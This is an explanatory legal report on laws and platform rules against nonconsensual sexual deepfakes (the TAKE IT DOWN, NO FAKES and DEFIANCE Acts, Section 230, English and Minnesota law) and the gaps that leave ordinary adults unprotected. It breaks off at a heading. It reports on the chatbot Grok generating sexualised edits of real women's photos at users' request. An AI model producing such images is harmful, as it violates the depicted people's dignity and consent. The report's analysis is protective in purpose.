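# Laws and platform rules against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and the ordinary adults they miss

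## Synthetic intimate images and the laws that apply to them

A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person made or altered with software, usually from an ordinary clothed photograph. From here on, the term refers only to images that the depicted person did not agree to, since those are the ones the laws concern. Since 2017 the software has gone from a hobby for people with technical skills to something anyone with a phone can use. Legislators have responded with new crimes, new rights to sue, removal duties for online platforms and, most recently, rules for the companies behind the tools. Much of this law was first developed to deal with private photographs leaked by former partners, forged pictures of famous women, and sexual images of children. It fits less well when a colleague or neighbour alters a photo of an adult with no public role.

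A leaked photo and a synthetic one can look alike and do similar damage, but the leaked photo records a real private moment, while the synthetic one may be made from a beach picture that the person posted herself. Laws against leaks often depend on whether the picture was private to begin with, and that test works badly when the private moment never took place. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of a 2022 federal statute that lets people sue whoever discloses their intimate images. Its text does not mention computer-made images, and it is unsettled whether the statute covers them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law of May 2025, has separate offences for the two. For a real photo, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or should have known that the person could reasonably expect privacy.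 For a computer-made one, they must show that she did not consent to its publication.

A sexual image of an invented person has no real subject who could refuse consent, ask for its removal or sue. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of how people share nudify tools on internet forums, therefore excludes fakes of fictional characters from its definition. But real and invented people can be hard to tell apart. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied images that the chatbot Grok produced on the social network X. The three of them independently labelled 200 conversations and sometimes could not tell whether a picture showed a real person.

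The terminology is also unsettled. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that scholars criticised the older phrase "revenge porn" and replaced it with "image-based sexual abuse", but it finds no agreed definition in the literature and many competing acronyms. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that campaigners also object to "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. Some terms also differ in scope. "Intimate" is broader than "explicit", so two studies or two statutes that seem to be about the same thing may cover different pictures.

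### How people make them

The easiest way to make a synthetic intimate image is with a nudify tool, which is an app, website or bot built or marketed to turn a clothed photo into a nude or sexual one. The user needs no technical knowledge. They upload one photo, often pay with credits, and get a result within minutes. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. The count doesn't show how many images people made, and some users may have wanted the apps for something else, but it gives an idea of how far the software has spread. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

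Downloadable image models take more effort to use. Developers release the files, so anyone can run the models on a private computer and train them further on new pictures. Ding and colleagues report almost 35,000 publicly shared variants adapted for deepfakes, most of them sexual. Once someone has downloaded a copy, no company can screen the images they make with it, and nobody can disable the copy. Removing the files from one hosting site also has limited effect. After one such site banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another.

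General chatbots with image editing are the newest way to make synthetic intimate images. Nobody built them for this, and their makers usually have rules against it, but a user can upload a photo of someone and ask the chatbot to change or remove clothing. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company could refuse each request.

Until recently, making and posting a sexual deepfake took four steps, whatever the tool, as Fontana and colleagues describe. A person found a capable tool, obtained and uploaded a photo of the target, generated the fake in private, and then posted it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and publishing it. That gap has closed on X, where a user replies to a woman's photo with a request to Grok and the altered picture appears as a public post in the same thread.

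To measure how often this happens, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In 50,041 of them, Grok had produced an image that was still available for analysis. A model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the image conversations. The researchers could not check consent. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user wrote as if they were the person in the photo, and excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

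The one-step sequence also complicates how laws divide responsibility. In the older sequence, one company supplied the tool, the user made and posted the image, and another company hosted it. Now the user types a sentence, and a single company may both make and host the image. Ding and colleagues observe that several US state laws punish the "creation" of these images without clearly defining who in that chain counts as the creator.

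### From a Reddit forum to a federal law

In December 2017, users of the discussion site Reddit were making nude pictures of famous women with face-swapping software. Their forum, r/deepfakes, gave the technique its name and had over 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a site that hosted fakes and offered technical help to people who wanted to make their own. The early software took skill and gave uneven results. By 2019, an app called DeepNude had made the process simpler and had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. In the 2020s, larger models produced realistic results from a single photo. The research firm Graphika, cited by Ding and colleagues, counted over 24 million visitors to 34 nudify services in September 2023.

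American states began passing laws against leaked intimate photos in about 2013, but only some of these laws mentioned altered photos. The best-known victims of fake images were children and a celebrity, and their cases helped push Congress to act. In 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, turned innocent photos of classmates into nudes and posted them on Snapchat, where they stayed for months until Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company himself. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post reached 45 million views before the platform removed it.

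Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not act before the session ended, so he had to reintroduce it. The House then passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. MrDeepFakes, which by then had over 650,000 users, had shut down about two weeks earlier because an unnamed service provider cut it off, not because the new law was enforced.

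### Four kinds of rule

Criminal law targets the person who makes, shares or threatens to share the image. Police investigate, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Federal prosecutors use the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and state prosecutors use their own states' statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person convicted under the federal Act of publishing an image of an adult faces up to two years in prison and forfeits the material. A criminal case offers the depicted person the offender's punishment and, before that, the help of investigators, who can demand records that she cannot. She has no control over the case, which ends if the prosecutor drops it.

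A victim decides for herself whether to bring a civil claim. A court can award her money and order the defendant to stop. But she has to know who he is and either pay for the case or find a lawyer who will wait to be paid. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, would give people depicted in sexual deepfakes a federal claim against those responsible. Some women have instead sued the company that made the tool. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images of them or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

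Requiring platforms to remove an image is a more modest remedy, but a much quicker one. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms, mostly sites and apps for users' own posts, to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, a process known as notice and removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. If a platform misses the deadline, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a complaint page. The agency decides whether to act on each complaint. In the European Union, the European Commission has a comparable enforcement role for the largest platforms. It opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026, partly over Grok's images.

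Duties on toolmakers apply earliest, because if a tool blocks the request, there is no image to remove or punish anyone for. They mainly protect future victims rather than people whose images already exist. Such duties are rare. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly target technology companies. Two of those, in California and New York, cover sites where images appear rather than the software that makes them. Minnesota went further just after that count. Its law forbids anyone who controls a website or app to let users nudify pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's summary of the lawsuit against the law by xAI, which makes Grok.

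State attorneys general do most of the enforcement of these laws. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Minnesota may collect fines while xAI's case continues. The judge ruled this way mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the ruling largely leaves open whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI has appealed. Attorneys general can also sue without a law written specifically for nudification apps. Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two states filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX, which now owns Grok, over sexual images of real people.

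### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post, so any American rule that holds a company liable for these images must contend with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three conditions for the protection. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", a term that courts read broadly to include web hosts as well as Google and Meta. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material. And someone else must have provided that material. A person who sues a forum merely for hosting a user's image will therefore usually lose. Section 230 does not protect the user who made the image, because he provided it.

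Federal criminal law is an exception. Under *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, nothing in it may impair the enforcement of section 223 or "any other Federal criminal statute", and Congress placed the TAKE IT DOWN Act's crimes in section 223. Federal prosecutors could in principle charge a platform that knowingly published such an image, although the Act has a separate defence for services that only provide access or a connection. The exception does little for the victim's own lawsuit, because most courts that have considered the point hold that a private person cannot use it to sue over a violation of criminal law. States may enforce only laws that are consistent with Section 230.

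The removal duty doesn't clearly fit either category, because the FTC enforces it through civil penalties, not prosecution. Congress did not state how the duty relates to Section 230. A platform might argue that Section 230 still protects it, while the FTC might argue that the newer law implicitly overrides the older one. The Congressional Research Service treats the question as one for the courts.

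Chatbots raise doubts about the third condition, that someone else provided the material. A company loses the protection for content that it helped to create or develop. Lawfare, writing about Grok's answers on whether pictures are authentic, says the more straightforward case is a user who makes an image elsewhere and posts it to X; the case is harder when the platform's own system generates the content. In March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal trial judge in California refused to apply Section 230 to fraudulent investment advertisements because Meta's AI tool had allegedly written and illustrated parts of them. On the same day he dismissed a companion case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread such advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the Bouck plaintiffs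 still lost in June, on securities law grounds. The March ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a chatbot that generates the nude image itself.

Even where Section 230 still applies, it may protect companies less than it used to. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, a post on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) objects that the statute's real value was getting weak cases dismissed as early as possible.

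### The coworker example

An invented case helps show how these laws differ. A man and a woman work in the same office. Both are adults, and neither has a public role. Without asking her, he uses an AI tool to alter a holiday photo of her, and the result looks real. The case has four versions, which differ in what he makes and what he does with it.

1. He makes a nude image of her and keeps it. Nobody else sees it.
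2. He sends the nude image to three friends in a private chat.
3. He posts the nude image on a public forum with her name.
4. He posts an image of her in a see-through swimsuit instead of a nude one.

From version 1 to version 3 the picture stays the same and the audience grows. Version 4 changes the picture.

People like her appear in the data. In the Grok study, Fontana and colleagues classed 80.9% of the targets as feminine-presenting and 22.7% as private individuals, people with no public role. The second figure is rough, since the model that sorted targets by public role matched human judgement only 52% of the time and often confused private individuals with people who post content for an audience. The data also include counterparts to Version 4. Requests to remove clothing or show more skin appeared in 42.2% of the confirmed conversations, but 14.7% involved a change of material or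 transparency, such as making a dress sheer, and 5.2% a change into swimwear.

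## Why celebrities and children have protections that ordinary adults lack

The woman in the coworker example is an adult with no public role, and both facts affect what the law can do for her. Suppose a man makes three copies of a fake picture of a sex act, identical except that one has a film star's face, one a 15-year-old's and one his coworker's. The star may have a property right in her likeness, and she can afford to enforce it. He probably commits a serious federal crime just by keeping the 15-year-old's picture. His coworker has neither advantage, although much of the difference between her position and the star's comes from money rather than law.

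### The film star

American law treats a celebrity's likeness partly as an asset. The right of publicity, which exists mainly in state law, lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. Donaldson (2026) notes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that people have no uniform federal protection against unauthorised replicas and must rely on a patchwork of state publicity and privacy laws.

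The history of this right begins with an unknown teenager, Abigail Roberson. In 1902 New York's highest court held that she could not sue a company that had put her portrait on flour advertisements without asking. The decision was unpopular, and a year later the state legislature let any living person sue if someone used their name or picture for advertising or trade without consent. A federal appeals court introduced the phrase "right of publicity" in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. By then the concern was more the price of an endorsement than the embarrassment of appearing in an advertisement.

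Most versions of the right of publicity require a commercial use. California's statute, for example, covers likenesses on products and in advertising. The right therefore usually does not apply when someone posts a fake on a forum for free, even if it depicts a celebrity. It is more likely to apply when someone charges for the fake. Some MrDeepFakes users charged an average of $87.50 for each custom video, according to a September 2025 CNBC report that Newsio reposted.

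Ohio protects a person's likeness only if it has commercial value, which excludes most people. New York and California have no such requirement, but an office worker who sued there would struggle to show much financial loss, since nobody would have paid for her endorsement. California sets a minimum award of $750, which would cover little of a lawyer's bill.

A star also has practical advantages. She has lawyers who can send demands the same day, a publicist who can get the story into the news, and probably an agent or studio with contacts at the platform. When the Taylor Swift fakes spread on X, the company temporarily blocked searches for her name, which an office worker could not expect. Swift's fame had also helped the pictures spread, however.

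### What the NO FAKES Act would add

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before Congress, would create a single federal right for every individual, celebrity or not, to decide whether others may use digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-made representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Under the text that came out of committee, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), an individual who knowingly made an unauthorised replica public would owe the person imitated at least $5,000 per work, or that person's actual losses plus the profits from the replica if that came to more. A star who lost a large licensing fee could claim far more than the minimum. For an office worker, two other provisions may matter more. She could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to make a platform identify an anonymous poster, and if she won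 her case, the defendant would have to pay her legal fees.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September one of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz, who had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he had voted for the bill in committee but thought it was not ready, partly because it might apply to satire. His objection left the bill without a vote of the full Senate.

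Even if the bill passed, it would not cover version 1 of the coworker example, in which the man keeps the nude image to himself, because he would be liable only for making it available to the public. The sponsors' substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), keeps that limit. For the same reason, it is doubtful that the bill would cover version 2, in which he sends the image to three friends. It would clearly cover version 3, in which he posts the image publicly with her name.

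The bill might also cover version 4, the realistic picture of her in a see-through swimsuit. It protects likeness, not sexual privacy, so it has no nudity test, and the picture could qualify even where a law on intimate images would not cover it. He might argue that the picture is satire or parody. The bill removes that defence for depictions of sexually explicit conduct, but a swimsuit picture probably does not count as one.

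Some of the bill's details do favour famous people. It would forbid products primarily designed to make replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals". That covers an AI model trained to imitate one film star, but arguably not a nudify tool that works on anyone's photo. The bill would also protect suppliers of products outside the definition from liability for replicas that their users publish. The coworker might therefore have no claim over the tool used to make a fake nude of her, even though the star could sue over the model that imitates her.

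Another provision excuses the publisher of an image that resembles a real person purely by coincidence if that person has no public recognition or her likeness has no commercial value. A star could therefore win a case that an office worker would lose. The provision would not help the man in the coworker example, because he started from her photo. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it only by showing recent authorised public use of the likeness. The sponsors' substitute counts the continued sale of a film as such use, so a film star's heirs would qualify easily, but an office worker's heirs would usually have no such use to show.

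The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill does not target the real privacy harms of AI replicas and would add another layer of internet censorship. Her first point is persuasive about version 1, because a right to license one's face is an awkward remedy for someone who never wanted the picture to exist.

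### The 15-year-old

Federal law on child pornography, which many specialists call child sexual abuse material, reaches much further into private conduct. Its definition includes pictures created or altered to show a recognisable real person under 18 engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if that person never took part in anything sexual. Possession alone can bring up to ten years in prison, or longer if the child is under 12. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a maximum of two years for publishing such a picture of an adult.

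A 15-year-old cannot make a sexual deepfake of herself lawful by consenting to it, and her parents cannot consent for her. This also makes the case easier to prove, because prosecutors must establish her age and identity but don't have to prove what she agreed to, as they would with an adult.

A plain nude image of a minor does not always show "sexually explicit conduct," which includes sex acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. The TAKE IT DOWN Act partly fills this gap by punishing people who publish nude images of minors to humiliate or harass them, or to arouse someone, but it does not punish people who merely keep such images.

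Different rules apply to images of wholly synthetic children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show minors, because making them had harmed no real child. The Court did not rule on altered pictures of identifiable children. Congress responded in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors that applies even if the minor does not exist. Under that law, prosecutors must show that the image is obscene, a test that includes whether it is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious value. They do not need to show obscenity if an altered picture of a real 15-year-old meets the definition of child pornography.

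Obscenity law is also weaker inside the home. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that the state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material there, but in 1990 it allowed states to punish home possession of child pornography. Even if a fake of the office worker were obscene, the 1969 rule would generally protect the man who keeps it at home, whether or not she had consented.

Platforms also have duties towards children that they do not have towards adults. An online service that learns of apparent child pornography must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. Federal law does not require services to search for this material, but many do, using shared lists of numerical fingerprints to find copies of known images. This method, called hash matching, cannot find a newly made fake until someone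 finds the image and adds its fingerprint to a list. Adults can submit fingerprints of their own images through a programme called StopNCII, but platforms choose whether to take part.

The table compares the three women's legal positions when the picture shows a sex act. It covers US federal law except where it mentions the states, some of which have broader criminal laws.

| | Film star | 15-year-old | Office worker |
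|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps the picture | No specific federal crime | Federal crime, even if nobody else sees it | No specific federal crime |
| He publishes it | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Child pornography law, with longer sentences | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Her consent | Prosecutors must disprove it | Irrelevant | Prosecutors must disprove it |
| Claim over commercial use of her face | Under many states' laws, often valuable | In some states, usually worth little | In some states, usually worth little |
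| Removal from a covered platform on valid request | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Platform must report the picture | No | Yes, once it knows | No |
| Shared fingerprint lists | Voluntary programme for adults | Established child protection lists | Voluntary programme for adults |

The first row matters most in practice. England and Wales had a similar gap. In 1994, Parliament extended the offence of making indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", including computer-made ones, about three decades before it created a comparable offence for images of adults.

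### More than 80 women in Minnesota

A case in Minneapolis shows how the gap affects ordinary adults. In June 2024 a woman found sexual images of people she knew on her estranged husband's computer. She photographed the screen and started telling the women. CNBC counted more than 80 of them. Molly Kelley, one of the women, said there were about 80 to 85 others, most of them in Minnesota, according to The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025). Both figures are estimates, since about half a dozen of the women were still unidentified when CNBC published its report.

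The man was a friend or acquaintance of the women. He took their photos from social media, including one from a family holiday and one from a graduation. Then he used DeepSwap, a site whose premium service cost $19.99 a month, to put their faces on other women's naked bodies in pictures and videos. He admitted to CNBC that he had made the images and said he felt guilty and ashamed.

The women went to the authorities. Jessica Guistolise, a technology consultant, and Kelley both filed police reports, and Guistolise obtained a restraining order. Megan Hurley took her images to her local police, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives, and contacted the FBI, which she says never replied. Kelley, who was a law student, did much of the legal analysis. She told CNBC that the man "did not break any laws that we're aware of". CNBC wrote, slightly more cautiously, that his actions may have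 been legal.

As far as anyone knew, the images had never left his computer, so laws against distribution did not apply. Minnesota's deepfake law punished people for sharing such images but not for making them, according to a summary of a later bill on file with the Minnesota Legislature (2025). The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) adds that the state's revenge porn statute did not apply because there was no sign he meant to share the images, and that having them was not a crime because all the women were adults. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not exist until the following May, and it would not have helped anyway because it covers publication and threats to publish.

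The women looked for proof that the deepfakes had been distributed. Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that Kelley searched pornography sites for copies. Hurley asked an ex-boyfriend and other male friends to take a screenshot if they ever came across her face in pornography. If one of the women had been 15, the files on the computer of the man who made the deepfakes would have been enough, without proof of distribution.

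The Optimist Daily also reports that no existing law let Kelley sue for restitution, but that is probably an overstatement. In 1998, in a case about a nude holiday photo that allegedly leaked from a Wal-Mart photo counter, Minnesota's Supreme Court recognised claims for intruding on someone's private affairs and for appropriating their likeness. It rejected a claim for showing someone in a false light, which would have suited a fake picture better. The women could have tried suing for intrusion or appropriation, but the man had used photos they had posted themselves and had not sold the results, so a lawsuit would have been expensive and might well have failed.

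The women did much of the work themselves. Kelley, who was six months pregnant when she found out, bought facial recognition software to identify the other women so that someone could tell them. She told CNBC the work was time-consuming and stressful. She also said she now avoids social media and never announced her second child's birth there.

People who want to keep posting photos have no reliable technical protection either. Some software adds invisible noise to a photo to stop AI tools from editing it. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these methods on pictures of 648 computer-generated people. Only one worked well, and only if the person protecting the photo had guessed exactly which area the attacker would edit. When the attacker enlarged and blurred that area, its score fell from 0.951 to as low as 0.283, where 1 means complete protection. The test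 covered tools that redraw the body, not face swaps like those in Minneapolis.

The group's campaign led to Minnesota's ban on nudification services. An amended version of the bill would have let a depicted person sue whoever created the image. The Minnesota House of Representatives' summary of the final law, *New law bans access to nudification technology*, instead describes a claim against the person who violated the law, and the ban on access applies to services rather than their users. Under that wording, a woman in Kelley's position could sue the site but probably not the friend who used it. Suing the site may also be difficult, since DeepSwap's website gave its location as Hong Kong and later as Dublin.

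### Who appears in these images, and who makes them

The Minnesota images would not appear in any study of public websites. Researchers can count only what they can find, and public sites tend to feature famous people. CNBC cites a study that found 43,000 sexual videos of nearly 4,000 people on MrDeepFakes in 2023. The site claimed to allow only celebrities, yet hundreds of those people had little or no public presence. Even so, we can infer little from the site's share of celebrities about the images that people make and keep at home. The Grok study has the same limitation because it covered only public posts.

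Surveys of the general population avoid that problem. In a study published in 2024, Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to having made, shared or threatened to share one. A general survey includes few celebrities, so nearly all of those victims must be ordinary people. The percentages are rough, because people cannot report fakes they don't know about, which lowers the first figure, and may hide what they have done, which lowers the second. The survey also predates much of the recent growth in nudify tools.

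The problem looks more common among teenagers. Quartz's *As AI-generated sexual deepfakes spread at massive scale* cites a 2024 survey in which one in 17 said they had been targets and one in ten said they personally knew someone who had been. The second figure does not show how many teenagers were targeted, because a whole class may know the same girl. Neither figure can be used to estimate the rate among adults, who do not spend their days with hundreds of people their own age.

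It is harder to say how often the maker is a partner, classmate or colleague. Quartz reports that ordinary women are often targeted by people they know, and the Minnesota case fits that pattern, but one case is not enough to estimate a rate. A public post shows the picture and perhaps a username, but not how the two people know each other. Police reports and victim surveys can record the relationship, but only if the woman learns that the images exist. The women in Minneapolis found out because the man's wife looked at his computer.

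### Wording, money and attention

The law favours famous people only in some ways. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects any identifiable adult, and fame can be a disadvantage under it. Its criminal offence for digital forgeries of adults does not cover what a person has voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or matters of public concern. Those exceptions are more likely to hurt an actress who has filmed nude scenes, or a politician, than an office worker. Defamation cases are also harder for public figures to win, because they must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, while a private person can often win by proving negligence.

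A few provisions favour famous people, such as Ohio's commercial value rule and parts of the NO FAKES Act, but they explain little of what happened in Minneapolis. A film star whose friend had kept the same kind of pictures of her on his computer would have faced the same gap in the criminal law, but she could have paid lawyers to try an uncertain claim and investigators to look for copies.

Famous people also find it easier to get lawmakers' attention. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes how leaders of the music industry body and Grammy-winning artists met 40 members of Congress to urge them to pass the bill. Hollywood, record labels and large technology companies also support it, according to S&P Global (2026). The Minnesota women did get a new state law after a video call with a state senator in August 2024, but it took almost two years.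 "This has taken every spare moment I have," Kelley said. They were also a group of more than 80 victims, including a law student, which gave them advantages that a single office worker would lack.

Many of the ordinary victims mentioned in the congressional debate are children. When Cruz argued for the TAKE IT DOWN Act in September 2024, he began with a high school girl whose classmate had shared a fake nude of her. Her parents had reported it to the platform without success (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024). Her story and the Aledo case, where Snapchat was slow to remove the images despite the existing law on child pornography, suggest that legal protection doesn't guarantee that children get help. Still, the United States has 61 task forces for internet crimes against children and no comparable network for adults.

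The gap between the 15-year-old's protection and the office worker's comes from the wording of the law. Congress could not close it just by copying the child pornography rules, because the Constitution treats sexual pictures of children and adults differently. In Senate testimony, law professor Ramsey (2024) listed child pornography and obscenity among the categories of speech that the First Amendment does not protect. A fake sexual picture of an adult does not automatically fall into either category, so a law against merely making or keeping one would need a justification that does not depend on the subject being a child.

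## Which images count as intimate, realistic and identifiable

A man who publishes a fake sexual picture of his coworker commits the federal crime only if the picture is intimate, looks real, and shows someone others can identify. In American law, "intimate" mostly means that the picture shows particular body parts or a sex act. A nude made with a good nudify tool from a clear photo of her face easily meets all three requirements. Much of what people make is harder to classify, including the see-through swimsuit in version 4 of the coworker example.

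### Intimate

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) borrows its definition of an "intimate visual depiction" from 15 U.S.C. 6851, the 2022 statute that lets people sue over leaked images, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. An image qualifies if it shows any of the following:

- a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or a woman's uncovered nipple
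- sexual fluids on a person's body or coming from it
- a person engaging in "sexually explicit conduct", a term from child pornography law that covers real or simulated sex acts and the lascivious exhibition of the genitals, anus or pubic area

Buttocks are not on the list, and neither are breasts if something hides the nipples.

In the statute's definition, Congress mistakenly placed sexually explicit conduct under sexual fluids, where it makes no grammatical sense. The Congressional Research Service reads the definition as if sexually explicit conduct were a separate item, and a court would probably do the same. The pending *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would list it separately.

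A picture taken in a public place counts only if the person did not voluntarily display what it shows or consent to the sexual conduct in it. This rule should not help the man in the coworker example, even if her holiday photo was taken on a crowded beach, because she never displayed the nudity he added.

The English test is broader and more detailed. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which Parliament amended in 2023, the image must show someone in an "intimate state". That includes taking part in a sexual act, doing anything else that a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, or having all or part of the genitals, buttocks or breasts exposed. Body parts count as exposed if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing, or if only underwear covers them. They also count if a hand, an object or a digital blur hides them, provided the hidden area is no larger than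 underwear would typically cover, so an image with just a black bar over each nipple still qualifies.

The main exception, which doesn't cover breastfeeding, is for things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". People ordinarily see bikinis in public, but not bras and knickers, so two edits that show the same amount of skin can have different legal results. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, cited the same statutory definition when it investigated X over Grok's images.

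Since 6 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has applied this test to a creation offence as well. The Act's term for such a synthetic picture is a "purported intimate image". Edits that add nothing intimate do not count as creating one. For example, someone who changed only the background of a topless photo that a woman had posted of herself would not commit the offence.

The American definition more clearly covers a portrait of a fully dressed woman doctored to show semen on her face, because the image fits the wording about sexual fluids. It is less obvious that she is in an "intimate state" under English law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created a separate offence of sharing a picture of someone with semen on or near it, whether or not the person is nude. The offence did not take effect when the Act passed.

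Minnesota went further than Congress in its ban on nudification services. Masnick and Moody (2026), in *nudification*, a collection of Techdirt posts, report that the state took its list of "intimate parts" from its sexual assault law. The list covers the genital area, groin, buttocks, breast and inner thigh. It makes sense for unwanted touching, since a hand on someone's inner thigh is usually sexual, but a picture of an inner thigh may just show someone in running shorts.

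### Realistic

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. The Act does not define "indistinguishable" or "authentic". The reasonable person is presumably someone who has never seen the depicted individual naked. A woman's husband might notice that a scar is missing from the image, but that should make no difference if an ordinary viewer would not notice.

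For child pornography, the U.S. Code defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the picture showed an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Congress did not tell courts to use it for images of adults, though they might. A pencil drawing of the coworker would not count as indistinguishable with or without that definition, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

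Labeled images are harder to classify. Suppose the man posts the nude image with "AI-generated" printed across the bottom. He could argue that the label is part of the whole picture, and that a reasonable person who reads it can tell the picture from a real one. A prosecutor would answer that the label does not change how the body looks. Miers (2025) criticizes the law in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, but her reading of the text supports the prosecutor. She thinks the standard could cover an image even if no viewer believed it was real.

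That seems the better reading, because a person may be unable to tell two pictures apart and still know from a label which one is fake. But the phrase "viewed as a whole" gives the defence an argument. Under the rule of lenity, courts also resolve ambiguities about the breadth of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Congressional Research Service raises this rule in connection with the Act's undefined word "publish", and a defendant could raise it here too.

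The argument would depend partly on where the label is. A caption beneath the post is not part of the picture, so it should help him less than a banner across her body. An invisible watermark is a signal in the pixels that only software can read, so it should not help him at all. A small logo in the corner probably makes little difference either, because genuine photos often carry logos.

An obvious flaw gives him a much better defence. If the woman has six fingers on one hand, or her neck doesn't meet her shoulders, a reasonable person can distinguish the picture from a real one just by looking at it. A clumsy fake can still humiliate her, especially if her colleagues see it, yet the man may escape conviction for the federal crime because of the flaws. Such flaws will be less common as the tools improve.

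For civil lawsuits, the DEFIANCE Act would keep the word "indistinguishable" but count an image regardless of any label, accompanying information or setting that suggests it is not authentic. A man who posted to a forum devoted to fakes could not use the forum's name as a defense. The reason given in the bill's findings is that labels do not reduce the harm to the person in the picture. The clause does not deal with visible flaws, so those would still help a defendant.

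The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no similar clause. That omission would be fairly weak support for a defence lawyer who argued that Congress knows how to make labels irrelevant and chose not to, because the DEFIANCE Act is still a bill and the Senate passed it eight months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect.

England's wording may be easier to satisfy. A purported intimate image must appear "to be, or to include" a photograph or film of the person. A drawing still doesn't qualify, but a real photo of the coworker's face on a badly matched nude body might, because it appears to include a photograph of her even if the join is visible.

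The realism test may apply only to the American crime, not to platforms' duty to remove images. The removal provisions use the term "intimate visual depictions" but never "digital forgeries". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may have left synthetic images out of the removal duty altogether, or the broader term may include them, since the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The second reading fits the text better. If courts adopt it, a platform might have to remove a labelled or clumsy fake that was not a crime to post.

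### Identifiable

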